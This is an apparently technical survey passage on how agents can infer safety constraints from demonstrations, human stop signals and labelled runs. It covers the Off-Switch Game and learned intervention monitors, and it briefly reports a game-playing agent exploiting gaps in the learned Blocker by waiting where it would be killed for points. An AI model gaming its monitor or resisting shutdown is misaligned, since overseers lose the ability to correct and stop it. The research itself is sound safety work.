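Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task game on a simulated four-legged ant, with 20 demonstrations for each of two constraints. One limited the ant's speed and the other kept it on one side of a slanted line. They told the program which quantity mattered and that the limit was linear, so it had little left to learn. The table compares ten rounds of the game with their adaptation of Chou and colleagues' elimination method. Reward and cost are relative to the demonstrator's.

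| Constraint | Method | Error in the constraint | Extra reward | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game | 0.000 | 72 | −134 |
| Position | Elimination, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | 1,958 |
| Speed | Game | 0.006 | 47 | 22 |
| Speed | Elimination, adapted | 0.246 | 28 | 135 |

The comparison is weak evidence about how elimination performs in its original form, because Kim and colleagues had to adapt it. Sampling better trajectories directly wasn't feasible for tasks of more than 1,000 steps, so they trained a policy to find them and replaced the integer program with regression. Their version also estimates the constraint only once. After one round, the game's error on the speed constraint was 0.249, about the same as adapted elimination's, so most of the game's advantage on that constraint came from repeating the two steps.

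The multi-task test used a maze with ten goals and two starting points for each. The ant could walk through the walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside them, and a neural network had to infer where the walls were. When the network was trained on one task, it added false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. It approximately recovered the maze when trained on all ten, and the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations after one round.

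Kim and colleagues tried learning a separate constraint from each of ten tasks and then combining them, but neither averaging the constraints nor taking their maximum worked. This makes sense, because a corridor that only one demonstrator uses looks forbidden in the other nine tasks. The experiment supports learning one constraint from pooled data, but it doesn't test the guarantee about new tasks, because the policies were evaluated on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations.

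*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* later used the game to infer the constraint, and *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the game recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failures themselves.

### When nobody knows the reward

The game requires the reward of every task to be known. This assumption is reasonable for a maze with marked goals, but less so for drivers who differ in how much they value speed or comfort.

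Getting the reward slightly wrong can lead to many more constraint violations. In one test, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. The resulting agents broke the constraint about two to six times as often on five simulated robots. A network can predict the reward's value well and still get its slope wrong, and the method's optimality conditions depend on the slope. Training the network to match the slope too eliminated the increase in violations for two robots and reduced it for the other three. But this requires the slope of the true reward, which isn't available to an observer who doesn't know the reward.

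Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid the problem by asking only which behaviour is certainly safe. They assume that each cost is a weighted sum of known features f(s,a), such as whether a car is speeding or too close to another car. Let f(π) be the features' expected discounted totals under policy π. With unknown weights w and an unknown budget ε, the constraint is w·f(π) ≤ ε. If two demonstrators meet it, any mixture with a share α of the first does too:

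$$w\cdot\big[\alpha f(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)f(\pi_2)\big]=\alpha\,w\cdot f(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot f(\pi_2)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The observer doesn't need to know w, ε or the number of constraints. Every policy whose feature totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals is safe, whatever the demonstrators were trying to achieve. These mixtures form the *convex hull* of the demonstrators' totals, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Each flat side of the hull is a linear limit on the feature totals, so the hull gives a list of costs and budgets that any constrained reinforcement learning program can use.

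Suppose the features are minutes of speeding and minutes of tailgating per trip, without discounting. One driver does neither. A second speeds for 4 minutes and never tailgates, and a third tailgates for 2 minutes and never speeds. Their hull is a triangle, which contains every average that satisfies

$$\text{speeding}+2\times\text{tailgating}\ \le\ 4$$

with neither number below zero. An agent may therefore speed for 2 minutes and tailgate for 1, which is halfway between the second and third drivers. It may not speed for 3 minutes and tailgate for 1, because that gives 5.

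The demonstrations can't show whether the second trip is safe. It is allowed if the true rules are at most 4 minutes of speeding and at most 2 of tailgating, but forbidden if the true rule is the inequality above, and all three drivers satisfy both versions. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy outside the hull is forbidden by some constraint consistent with the demonstrations. Without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed safe.

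A fourth driver who safely speeds for 4 minutes and tailgates for 2 would expand the triangle into a rectangle and permit the disputed trip. If the drivers are also optimal for rewards that are linear in these two features, the observer can use the earlier elimination argument to prove that some trips are unsafe, even without knowing the rewards. The fourth driver must like at least one of speeding and tailgating and dislike neither, since otherwise they would have driven like one of the others. They would have preferred a trip with 5 minutes of speeding and 3 of tailgating, so a constraint must have prevented it. The observer still can't tell whether a trip with 5 minutes of speeding and 1 of tailgating is safe.

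The hull can also be too strict. If every recorded driver had sped for at least a minute, the hull would exclude an agent that never speeds, because the method doesn't encode that less speeding is safer.

### Choosing features decides what the agent can do

Kim and colleagues object that Lindner's method can only replay what the demonstrators did, and so might do very badly on a new task. Whether this is true depends on the features. It is largely true when the features record every visit to every state and action, because a linear reward is highest at a corner of the convex hull of the demonstrations, and each corner is one of the demonstrations.

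Lindner and colleagues tested their method on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells, ten cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, and four constraints. The method was always safe, and its reward approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations. But a simple baseline that stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new reward did exactly as well, even after the goals moved. The stored policies became unsafe only when the researchers made the slippery grid deterministic, while the inferred constraints still worked.

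With a few well-chosen features, the agent can do a task that was never demonstrated. In a driving simulator, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns at an intersection, but the agent still went straight safely, because the features covered only speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. The stored policies couldn't go straight at all. If the features had also recorded whether a car went straight, every demonstration would have scored zero on that feature, and the hull would have forbidden going straight.

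The designer therefore supplies much of the information about the constraints by choosing the features. In this test, the four features were exactly the quantities that the true constraints limited. Lindner and colleagues note that the method also works with all nine of the simulator's features, but then needs more varied demonstrations to learn that the other five are harmless.

These tests counted a policy as safe if it stayed within the budgets, and the true budget allowed collisions in up to 5 percent of steps (after discounting). Every policy the method found inside the hull was safe by that standard. Policies from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which explains the demonstrations with rewards alone, mostly avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became more common when the researchers added the learned penalty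 to a new reward, probably because the penalty's size no longer suited the task. Kim's game can adapt more here because it gives each task its own multiplier λ_k.

A new task may need behaviour outside the hull. If an emergency trip requires 6 minutes of speeding, the agent in the driving example will speed for at most 4, even if it arrives too late. The method gives it no way to weigh urgency against caution. The only remedy is a demonstration in which someone safely does what the task requires.

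Even a task that fits inside the hull can fail if the hull is small. In the driving tests, the policy search sometimes found no policy that met the inferred limits. The car then switched to a default controller, which stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. The researchers had to supply this controller and know that it was safe. With about 200 demonstrations, the agent earned a high reward.

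In theory, the loss from staying inside the hull shrinks to zero as demonstrators are added, if they are optimal or noisily rational and new rewards come from the same distribution as theirs. For a safe set with four corners, like the rectangle, the formula for optimal demonstrators gives about 350 as the number needed to bring the chance of any loss on a new task down to 5 percent, and a tighter estimate of the same sum gives about 30. But the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features, and additional tests confirmed that more features require more demonstrations. Estimating each demonstrator's averages from a few recordings adds another error, which can make the hull slightly unsafe.

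### Learning preferences and constraints together

Shah and colleagues infer both the rewards and the constraint from demonstrators who preferred either grass or rocks. Each demonstrator type k has its own weights w_k for the kinds of ground, and all types share a set C of forbidden cells. The recordings are not labeled with who made them.

The method uses *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and fitting the model to the guesses. The first step computes the probability that type k produced trajectory i:

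$$q_{ik}=\frac{p_k\,P(\tau_i\mid C,w_k)}{\sum_j p_j\,P(\tau_i\mid C,w_j)}$$

Here p_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the demonstrations, and P is the noisily rational model. If the two types are equally common and a route is e² times as likely under P for grass lovers as for rock lovers, there is an 88 percent probability that the route came from a grass lover.

The second step sets each share to the average of these probabilities and adjusts each type's weights to fit the trajectories, giving more influence to trajectories that are more likely to belong to that type. It then adds forbidden cells one at a time, as in Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm, and the program repeats both steps with the new constraint.

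Demonstrators with different preferences help for the same reason that different tasks do. If demonstrators who prefer grass avoid one patch of grass that would have suited them, a constraint on that patch explains this better than a dislike of grass, because the weights apply to a whole type of ground and can't single out one cell.

That also means the method has trouble when a ban covers a whole kind of ground, such as the water in the main test. It marked the water as forbidden and also gave it a negative weight for each type, so the ban and the weights both account for the same avoidance. The difference between a ban and a dislike matters if the agent later works for someone who doesn't mind water.

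On data from two types, the method found 2 percentage points more of the forbidden cells when it modelled both types instead of one, and the share of marked cells that were truly forbidden rose by about 1 point. Both gains are small compared with the variation between data sets. False constraints became less common as Shah and colleagues added demonstrations, and slightly more common when they enlarged the grid from 25 to 100 cells but kept the number of demonstrations at 20. The user has to choose the number of types in advance, and the method can't infer soft constraints.

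### What each approach needs and guarantees

| | Kim and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Known for each task | Unknown | Unknown weights on known features |
| Other knowledge | A set of candidate constraints | Features in which costs are linear | How the world moves, and the number of types |
| Constraint | Limit on expected cost | One or more limits on expected cost | Forbidden states |
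| Guarantee | Cost and reward near the demonstrators', averaged over tasks | Every policy in the hull is safe | No guarantee for new tasks |
| Effect of more varied tasks | Fewer false constraints, with smaller average error | The hull grows or stays the same | Fewer unvisited states left to forbid |

Lindner's method starts by forbidding everything the demonstrations don't prove safe, so if its assumptions hold, too little data can reduce reward but not safety. The other two methods can forbid safe behaviour or permit unsafe behaviour. With too few tasks, Kim's game may produce a constraint that fits the demonstrators but fails to rule out a real hazard, and Shah's search may stop before it reaches such a hazard. Their advantage is that they can permit behaviour that no mixture of demonstrations covers. Lindner's method is the better choice for a car that can safely stop and wait. A machine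 that has to finish an unfamiliar job may need one of the others, with an independent check on its behaviour.

All three approaches fail if the demonstrators don't share the constraint. The second person in the three-route example might have a permit to enter B, and an observer who doesn't know this will let the agent enter B too. In Lindner's method, one such person can expand the hull for everyone. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method that first groups the recordings by who probably made them, then infers a separate constraint for each group. But splitting the data loses some of the benefit of pooling it, because a walk through B by one group no longer shows that B is allowed for another.

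## Inferring constraints from stop signals

Unlike a safe demonstration, a stop is direct evidence of danger, but people usually stop a machine before it reaches the dangerous place. To find that place, the observer needs a model of how the supervisor decides when to stop the machine.

Poletti and colleagues propose this one:

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ \pi\Big]\Big)$$

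Here π is the policy that the supervisor expects the machine to follow from state s, and c is the unknown, nonnegative cost function. The expectation is the total future cost that the supervisor predicts, with later costs given less weight. If this total is zero, the supervisor never stops the machine.

The parameter α measures the supervisor's caution, which Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) call "worriedness" in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*. The discount factor γ measures foresight, and it can differ from the discount factor in the machine's own task. The table gives the probability of a stop at a single step when one hazard with a cost of 1 lies ahead.

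| Supervisor | Three steps before the hazard | At the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, γ = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| α = 3, γ = 0.8 (more cautious) | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| α = 1, γ = 0.5 (less foresight) | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The supervisor decides again at every step whether to stop the machine. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, a machine that starts three steps away has an 86 percent chance of being stopped before it arrives.

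A single stop can't show whether a hazard is severe and distant or milder and nearby. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, a cost of 1 three steps ahead is weighted to 0.8³ = 0.512, so it gives the same stop probability, 0.40, as an immediate cost of 0.512. Stops at several distances can separate the two cases, because the stop probability rises to 0.63 as the machine nears the severe hazard but never exceeds 0.40 for the milder one.

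The observer also has to assume a value for α, because the stops depend only on the product of α and the cost. The size of the cost matters because the agent maximises its reward minus the inferred cost. If the supervisor is twice as cautious as the observer assumes, every inferred cost is twice as large as it should be.

Another problem is that the supervisor may misjudge which policy π the machine is following. Suppose a machine in the three-route example walks towards A but plans to turn off at the last corner and take the third route. A supervisor who expects it to go straight on will probably stop it. Poletti and colleagues record each stop together with the policy the machine was actually following, so the observer would look for the danger on the third route, which is harmless. This mistake is easy to make during training, when the machine's policy keeps changing and the supervisor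 has only seen earlier versions.

### Learning from stops and from silence

Suppose a machine walks along a street of numbered cells, starting at cell 0, and a supervisor with α = 1 and γ = 0.8 stops it at cell 2. The observer knows that there is one hazard with a cost of 1, at either cell 3 or cell 5, and initially considers both equally likely.

Based on the stop alone, the chance that the hazard is at cell 3 is 58 percent, because the probability of the stop is 0.55 if the hazard is one step ahead, at cell 3, and 0.40 if it is three steps ahead, at cell 5. But the supervisor also let the machine pass cells 0 and 1, which has a probability of 0.32 if the hazard is at cell 3 and 0.48 if it is at cell 5. With both pieces of evidence, the chance that the hazard is at cell 3 falls to 48 percent.

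If the machine later moves as far as cell 3 without a stop, the chance falls to 24 percent. It stays above zero because this supervisor fails to react 37 percent of the time even when the machine is at the hazard. A safe demonstrator who walks through cell 3 would rule out a hard constraint there at once. The lack of a stop is weaker evidence, to a degree that depends on α.

Silence is also easy to add up. The logarithm of its probability at one step is −α times the expected future cost, so a long silent run contributes the sum of these terms. Suppose the cost of only one kind of place is unknown, and the observer starts with an exponential distribution for it, which favours small values. If stops are rare, the updated distribution is approximately a gamma distribution, with mean

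$$\mathbb E[c]\approx\frac{\text{number of stops}+1}{\text{prior rate}+\text{silent exposure}}$$

The exposure at one step is α times the discounted number of visits the supervisor expects. With a prior rate of 1 and 90 silent steps with an exposure of 0.1 each, the estimate is 0.1 if there are no stops and 0.4 if there are three.

Poletti and colleagues have many unknown costs, so they write the cost as a weighted sum of features and infer the weights. The features come from the last hidden layer of the network that estimates the agent's future reward. They fit the weights to the recorded stops and silences with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random search like Papadimitriou and Brown's, using an exponential starting distribution. The agent then improves its policy under the new cost estimate, and the process repeats with the supervisor watching again.

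### A simulated supervisor and 100 volunteers

The test took place in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A point-like robot had to reach a goal in an area with five fixed hazards. It began with 500 epochs of ordinary training that ignored the hazards, then went through the loop 100 times, receiving ten pieces of feedback each time. It was compared with three agents trained without feedback for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 epochs.

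The agent that learned from stops violated the constraint less and earned about five times as much reward as the best of the other three. Safety and reward don't conflict much here, because the environment resets whenever the robot reaches a hazard, which interrupts its progress towards the goal.

The supervisor in this test was a program that followed the formula with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, so the result shows that the observer can recover useful costs when its model of the supervisor is correct. The researchers separately investigated whether people behave like the model, using 100 volunteers.

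Each volunteer watched nine videos of a robot that had not learned to avoid hazards. For each video, they decided whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which time step. Every video lasted 5,000 time steps and contained at most one collision. The goal and hazards stayed in place, while the robot's starting point varied.

For four of the videos, Poletti and colleagues compared the volunteers' answers with the model's stops, keeping α at 1 and trying γ = 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98. In the first, third and fourth videos, the volunteers' median stopping time was close to the model's time for at least one value of γ. In the second video, none of the four values gave a close match.

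This is modest support for the model. With four values of γ to choose from, it is fairly easy to match one video, but a useful model should fit all the videos with the same γ. The median also hides differences between people, which matter because a real machine may have just one supervisor. Because the volunteers named a time step instead of pressing a button during a live run, the study provides little evidence about slow reactions.

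### Copying the supervisor

An older method predicts when people will intervene without a theory of why they do. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block catastrophic actions before they took effect. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would block it. Once the Blocker was accurate enough, it replaced the person permanently.

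The researchers chose one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Two of them acted as supervisors for about four and a half hours per game. After that, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut deaths fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

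All three catastrophes are avoidable at the last moment, so the supervisors could wait until the agent proposed the fatal action. This made the labels much easier to interpret than early stops. If a supervisor habitually halts a machine one street before A, a classifier trained on those stops will learn to forbid that street, even to a machine using it to get somewhere else. A model like Poletti and colleagues' can avoid this because it accounts for where the machine is heading.

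The Road Runner agent also exposed errors in the Blocker. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level and collect more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting a few mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

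The supervisor's time is a bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$\text{time}=\text{time per label}\times\frac{\text{all observations}}{\text{catastrophic ones}}\times\text{catastrophic examples needed}$$

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Learning from interventions therefore takes more of the supervisor's time when the machine already behaves well.

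Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, need far fewer examples. They store the states in which a person ended a run and treat any state close enough to one of them as suspect. To set the distance threshold, they use the fact that a new stop from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the N earlier ones. For a miss rate of at most ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest distance score, where

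$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

With 25 stops and ε = 0.1, k is 24. A useful guarantee of a miss rate below 1 in 26, or about 4 percent, would require more stops.

This guarantee holds even if the distance measure is poor, but a poor measure makes the suspect region larger and causes more false alarms. The guarantee covers only the states in which the same person would stop the same policy, so the system may not warn of dangers that the person is careless about. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the region reflects the labeller's caution, and suggest that labellers who want earlier warnings mark a state several steps before the failure.

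### A stop as a choice

In the formula with α and γ, the supervisor reacts to danger and ignores the value of the trip. Another approach models the supervisor as choosing between letting the machine continue and stopping it, which gives up what it would have achieved.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies the simplest case. A robot proposes an action without knowing U, the action's value to a person. The person can allow the action or switch the robot off, which has a value of zero. A rational person switches it off exactly when U is negative, so both stopping the robot and letting it act give information about U. The main result is that a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working if it is unsure whether U is positive or negative and expects the person to choose rationally. A person who presses the switch at random, such as the paper's example of a toddler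 travelling alone in a self-driving car, provides no information about U.

*The Off-Switch Game* covers a single decision. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to a whole trajectory, using the noisily rational model:

$$P(\text{stop})=\frac{e^{\beta R(\text{halt})}}{e^{\beta R(\text{halt})}+e^{\beta R(\text{continue})}}$$

R(continue) is the total reward of the machine's planned trajectory, including any penalties. R(halt) is the reward if the machine stays where it is for the remaining time.

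Suppose a machine starts along the first route, which has a reward of −2 minus an unknown penalty w for passing through A. If being stuck in the street all day has a reward of −10, a perfectly rational supervisor stops the machine only if w is at least 8. A detour along the third route would show only that w is at least 2. The stop is stronger evidence because the supervisor gave up the whole trip. If the supervisor lets the machine continue, w is at most 8. A supervisor with β = 1 would stop the machine 88 percent of the time if the penalty were 10, but only 2 percent if it were 4.

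These figures depend on what the supervisor expects to happen after the stop. If the supervisor plans to send the machine along the third route immediately, they are comparing the first route with a reward of −4 rather than −10, and the stop shows only that w is at least 2. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who misjudges the options a person had in mind can infer the wrong reward.

The two models also differ in what an observer infers when the supervisor doesn't send a stop signal. If a supervisor lets an ambulance drive through a dangerous junction, this counts as evidence that the junction is fairly safe under the model with α and γ. Under the choice model, the supervisor may know about the danger and consider the trip worth it. The choice model is therefore better for learning from trips of very different importance, provided the rewards are known.

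Someone may also keep silent because stopping the machine is difficult. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model people who take over a robot's controls. In their model, a person intervenes with probability

$$\Phi\big(Q(\text{own action})-\mathbb E[Q(\text{robot's expected action})]-k\big)$$

The method models the probability that a person intervenes as Φ(ΔQ − k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ΔQ is how much more valuable the person's own action is than the robot's, and k is the effort of intervening. If the person's action is better by 1, they intervene 84 percent of the time when k = 0, but only 16 percent of the time when k = 2. If they don't intervene, the method takes this to mean that the robot's behaviour was good enough not to justify the effort. It learns what the person expects the robot to do along with the robot's new policy. In four simulated tasks, it did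 at least as well as five other methods after 15 recorded runs, but the simulated supervisors followed the same intervention model that the method assumes.

Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous, since a humanoid halted in mid-stride may fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a network, trained on simulated stops from many states, that estimates the probability that a stop will end safely. A supervisor who knows that a stop would probably cause a fall may let a risky movement continue, and an observer who ignores this possibility will mistake the movement for a safe one.

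A supervisor's choice to stop the machine rather than give another kind of feedback can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that if the supervisor could have steered the machine or told it what to do, switching it off suggests that a small correction wouldn't have been enough. This inference fails if the off switch was just the closest control. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) revisits the original game with people who have limited rationality and can't always compare two outcomes. Such a person may stop the machine without having thought that halting was better.

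### When only the whole run is labelled

The observer can at least tell from a live stop when the supervisor became worried. Someone who reviews recordings afterwards may only label each run safe or unsafe, and the observer then has to work out which step made a run unsafe. This problem is called *credit assignment*.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, divide runs into segments and ask for one label per segment, which is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. As in Malik's method, the probability that the whole segment is safe is the product of the steps' probabilities p(s,a), which for long segments is so close to zero that training becomes unstable. Their method, RLSF, therefore replaces one term for the unsafe segments:

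$$1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\prod_t\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that at least one step is unsafe, and the right side is the probability that all steps are unsafe. In effect, every step gets the label of its segment. An unsafe step always gets the correct label, while a safe step gets a mixture of correct and incorrect labels. The best estimate for a safe step is the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF forbids a step if this share is below one half.

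RLSF can wrongly forbid the walker's front door, for example. If seven of the first ten trips through it are unsafe, only 30 percent are safe, so RLSF forbids the door. If the next ten trips are all safe, the share rises to 65 percent and RLSF allows the door again. Shorter segments also help, but only labels for single steps are certain to prevent the error.

With enough feedback about every state, RLSF can overestimate the cost but not underestimate it, so an agent that keeps the inferred cost within the budget also keeps the true cost within it. In seven of eleven simulated tasks, RLSF earned at least about 80 percent of the reward of the best agent that knew the true cost. Four of the eleven tasks used labels for single steps, so they don't test credit assignment. In all eleven, a program with access to the true cost supplied the labels.

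Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the budget. A run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget, and the observer knows neither the budget nor the cost of any step. Their method, TraCeS, estimates the probability that the run is still safe after each step and gives the step a score:

$$\text{score}_t=\frac{P(\text{safe up to step }t)}{P(\text{safe up to step }t-1)}$$

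Each step's score is the probability that the run is safe after the step, divided by the probability before it. If the probability stays at 0.9, the step scores 1. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores one third and is treated as mainly responsible for the run being unsafe. The scores multiply to give the probability for the whole run, so their logarithms add up and can replace the costs in an ordinary constrained learning program. The method assumes that a run can't become safer again after a violation.

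The table gives the average reward and then the average true cost. The true budget was 25, which RLSF knew and TraCeS did not.

| Task | Cost and budget known | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Car, circle | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
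| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks in the study. RLSF often stayed far below the budget, as expected from a method that overestimates costs, but exceeded it with the car. For the half-cheetah and the walker, TraCeS used much more of the budget than RLSF but still earned less reward.

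TraCeS tends to assign the most blame to the few steps just after the total cost passes 25, because that is when the label changes. Earlier violations get less blame even if they were just as bad. This scoring helps an agent stay within its budget but is a poor guide to which places are dangerous.

Both methods need a lot of labels. In the six tasks, TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs and RLSF about 3,200 to 15,200. At one minute per run, a person would need between 46 and 97 hours to label the runs for TraCeS. These labels also all came from programs, so the results don't show how well either method works when people make labelling mistakes.

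### Late, missing and mistaken stops

People take time to react. Suppose a supervisor decides to stop a machine three steps before a hazard, but it moves another two steps before they press the button. An observer who expects stops three steps ahead will place the hazard two steps too far ahead and may treat the real one as safe. If the machine has already passed the hazard when it stops, the observer will look for the danger in the wrong direction. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down to give the supervisor time to react, which isn't possible for a car in traffic. When the machine can't be slowed down, the observer has to estimate the delay and shift each stop back by that amount.

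A supervisor's silence is weaker evidence of safety if the supervisor may be distracted. Suppose a machine passes through a possibly hazardous place ten times in one session without a stop. If an attentive supervisor would react to a hazard on 63 percent of passes, the chance of ten silent passes through a real hazard is about 1 in 22,000, so the place looks almost certainly safe. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the supervisor was distracted for the whole session, the chance of silence is at least 10 percent even if the place is hazardous. No amount of silence in that session can reduce the odds of a hazard by more than a factor of ten. Ten short sessions on different days would be much better evidence than one long one.

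The formula with α and γ does not allow for false alarms. A supervisor who expects no cost never stops the machine, so any stop must mean there is some danger ahead. Suppose the observer initially assigns a 10 percent chance to a hazard three steps ahead and a 90 percent chance to no hazard. After one stop, the chance of a hazard rises to 100 percent. If the observer allows for a 2 percent chance of an accidental stop at each step, it rises only to 70 percent.

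Some false alarms are systematic, because the supervisor misunderstands what the robot can do. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, assume that a supervisor intervenes when a robot leaves the set of states that would be safe if the supervisor's idea of its dynamics were correct. For example, someone who thinks a robot needs three metres to brake will stop it when it comes within three metres of a wall, even if it needs only one. The researchers learned this set and made the robots stay inside it. In a user study, this led to significantly fewer needless interventions than an ordinary safety controller (p = 0.0328).

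A supervisor who raises fewer false alarms can still have wrong beliefs about the robot. Someone who overestimates its brakes will stop it too late, and an observer who copies their judgement will infer a constraint that is too loose. In this case, the observer should combine the supervisor's view of what counts as harm with a more accurate model of how the robot moves.

Supervisors also intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. People tended to take over when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps, or had lost some, while the quality of its current action was nearly the same whether or not they took over. The researchers' model therefore assigns a higher probability to an intervention when the estimated value of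 the robot's situation has risen by less than a threshold over the last k steps.

These people were helping a robot finish a task, so the study doesn't show that they would ignore a sudden danger. But many real supervisors have only one button for both preventing harm and helping a stuck robot. If a robot hesitates in a harmless corridor and its supervisor impatiently stops it, a model that attributes every stop to expected harm will infer a hazard there. Saunders and colleagues suggest recording an explanation along with each label. Even a separate "stuck" button would let the observer exclude such stops, though it would mean a little more work for the supervisor.

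## Training an agent to avoid being stopped

A designer can also use stop signals without inferring a constraint from them. The agent gets a reward of −1 whenever a supervisor stops it and 0 at every other step, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to trigger fewer stops. The designer needs neither the task reward nor a probabilistic model of the supervisor.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for robots whose supervisors can briefly take over the controls. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has spotted the problem, but a car that copies the driver only learns to brake late. RLIF instead puts the −1 on the car's last action before the intervention. As the car learns the long-term value of its actions, the penalty also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to the intervention, so the car learns to avoid such situations.

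Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors whose skill ranged from about 10 to 110 percent of a reference expert's. An informed supervisor usually intervened when its own action had a higher estimated value than the agent's by more than a set margin, with the values estimated separately. The table gives average scores, with the reference expert at 100. The last column is for HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections.

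| Task | RLIF, informed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

RLIF can produce an agent that is much better than its supervisor. On the hopper task, the agent scored 108 with a supervisor that scored about 15. The timing of the interventions clearly matters, but the hopper agent still scored 91 when they were random, so some of the success has another source. On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned in about 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and then succeeded every time.

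The informed supervisors objected to any sufficiently bad action, anywhere in the task. Someone who stops a machine only when it is in danger gives it much less guidance.

### The policies with the fewest stops

Suppose a machine always returns to the same junction, where it turns left or right. Its occupancy measure has two entries, the share x of left turns and the share 1 − x of right turns, so every policy is a point on a line segment between "always left" and "always right". If the supervisor stops half of the left turns and none of the right turns, the expected number of stops per turn is 0.5x, which falls linearly along the segment and is lowest at "always right". If the supervisor stops the same fraction of left and right turns, the expected number is the same everywhere on the segment, so avoiding stops doesn't favor any policy.

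With three possible turns, the segment becomes a triangle with one corner for each turn. If the supervisor stops only the first turn, the whole edge between the other two corners is free of stops. If the supervisor stops the first two turns, only the third corner is.

Pronovost and colleagues generalise this picture. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides that can have many dimensions. If h(s,a) is the probability that the supervisor stops action a in state s, the expected rate of stops is

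$$I(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,h(s,a)$$

This is linear in the occupancy measure ρ, so the policies with the fewest stops form a *face* of the polytope, such as a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. The result assumes that the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, so it is an idealisation for a neural network that can represent only some policies.

The size of the face depends on what the supervisor stops. On a route with ten junctions and two possible turns at each, where either turn leads to the next junction, there are 1,024 ways to fix the turns. Only one of them remains if the supervisor stops every departure from the best turn, but 512 remain, along with every random mixture of those, if the supervisor stops only one bad turn at one junction.

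If at least one policy never triggers a stop, the face consists of all the policies that avoid certain actions. These actions include some that the supervisor never stops but that lead to states where a stop is unavoidable. Training an agent to avoid stops therefore imposes a hard constraint on it, although nobody wrote the constraint down. The training doesn't determine how the agent behaves within that constraint.

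### A lander that never lands

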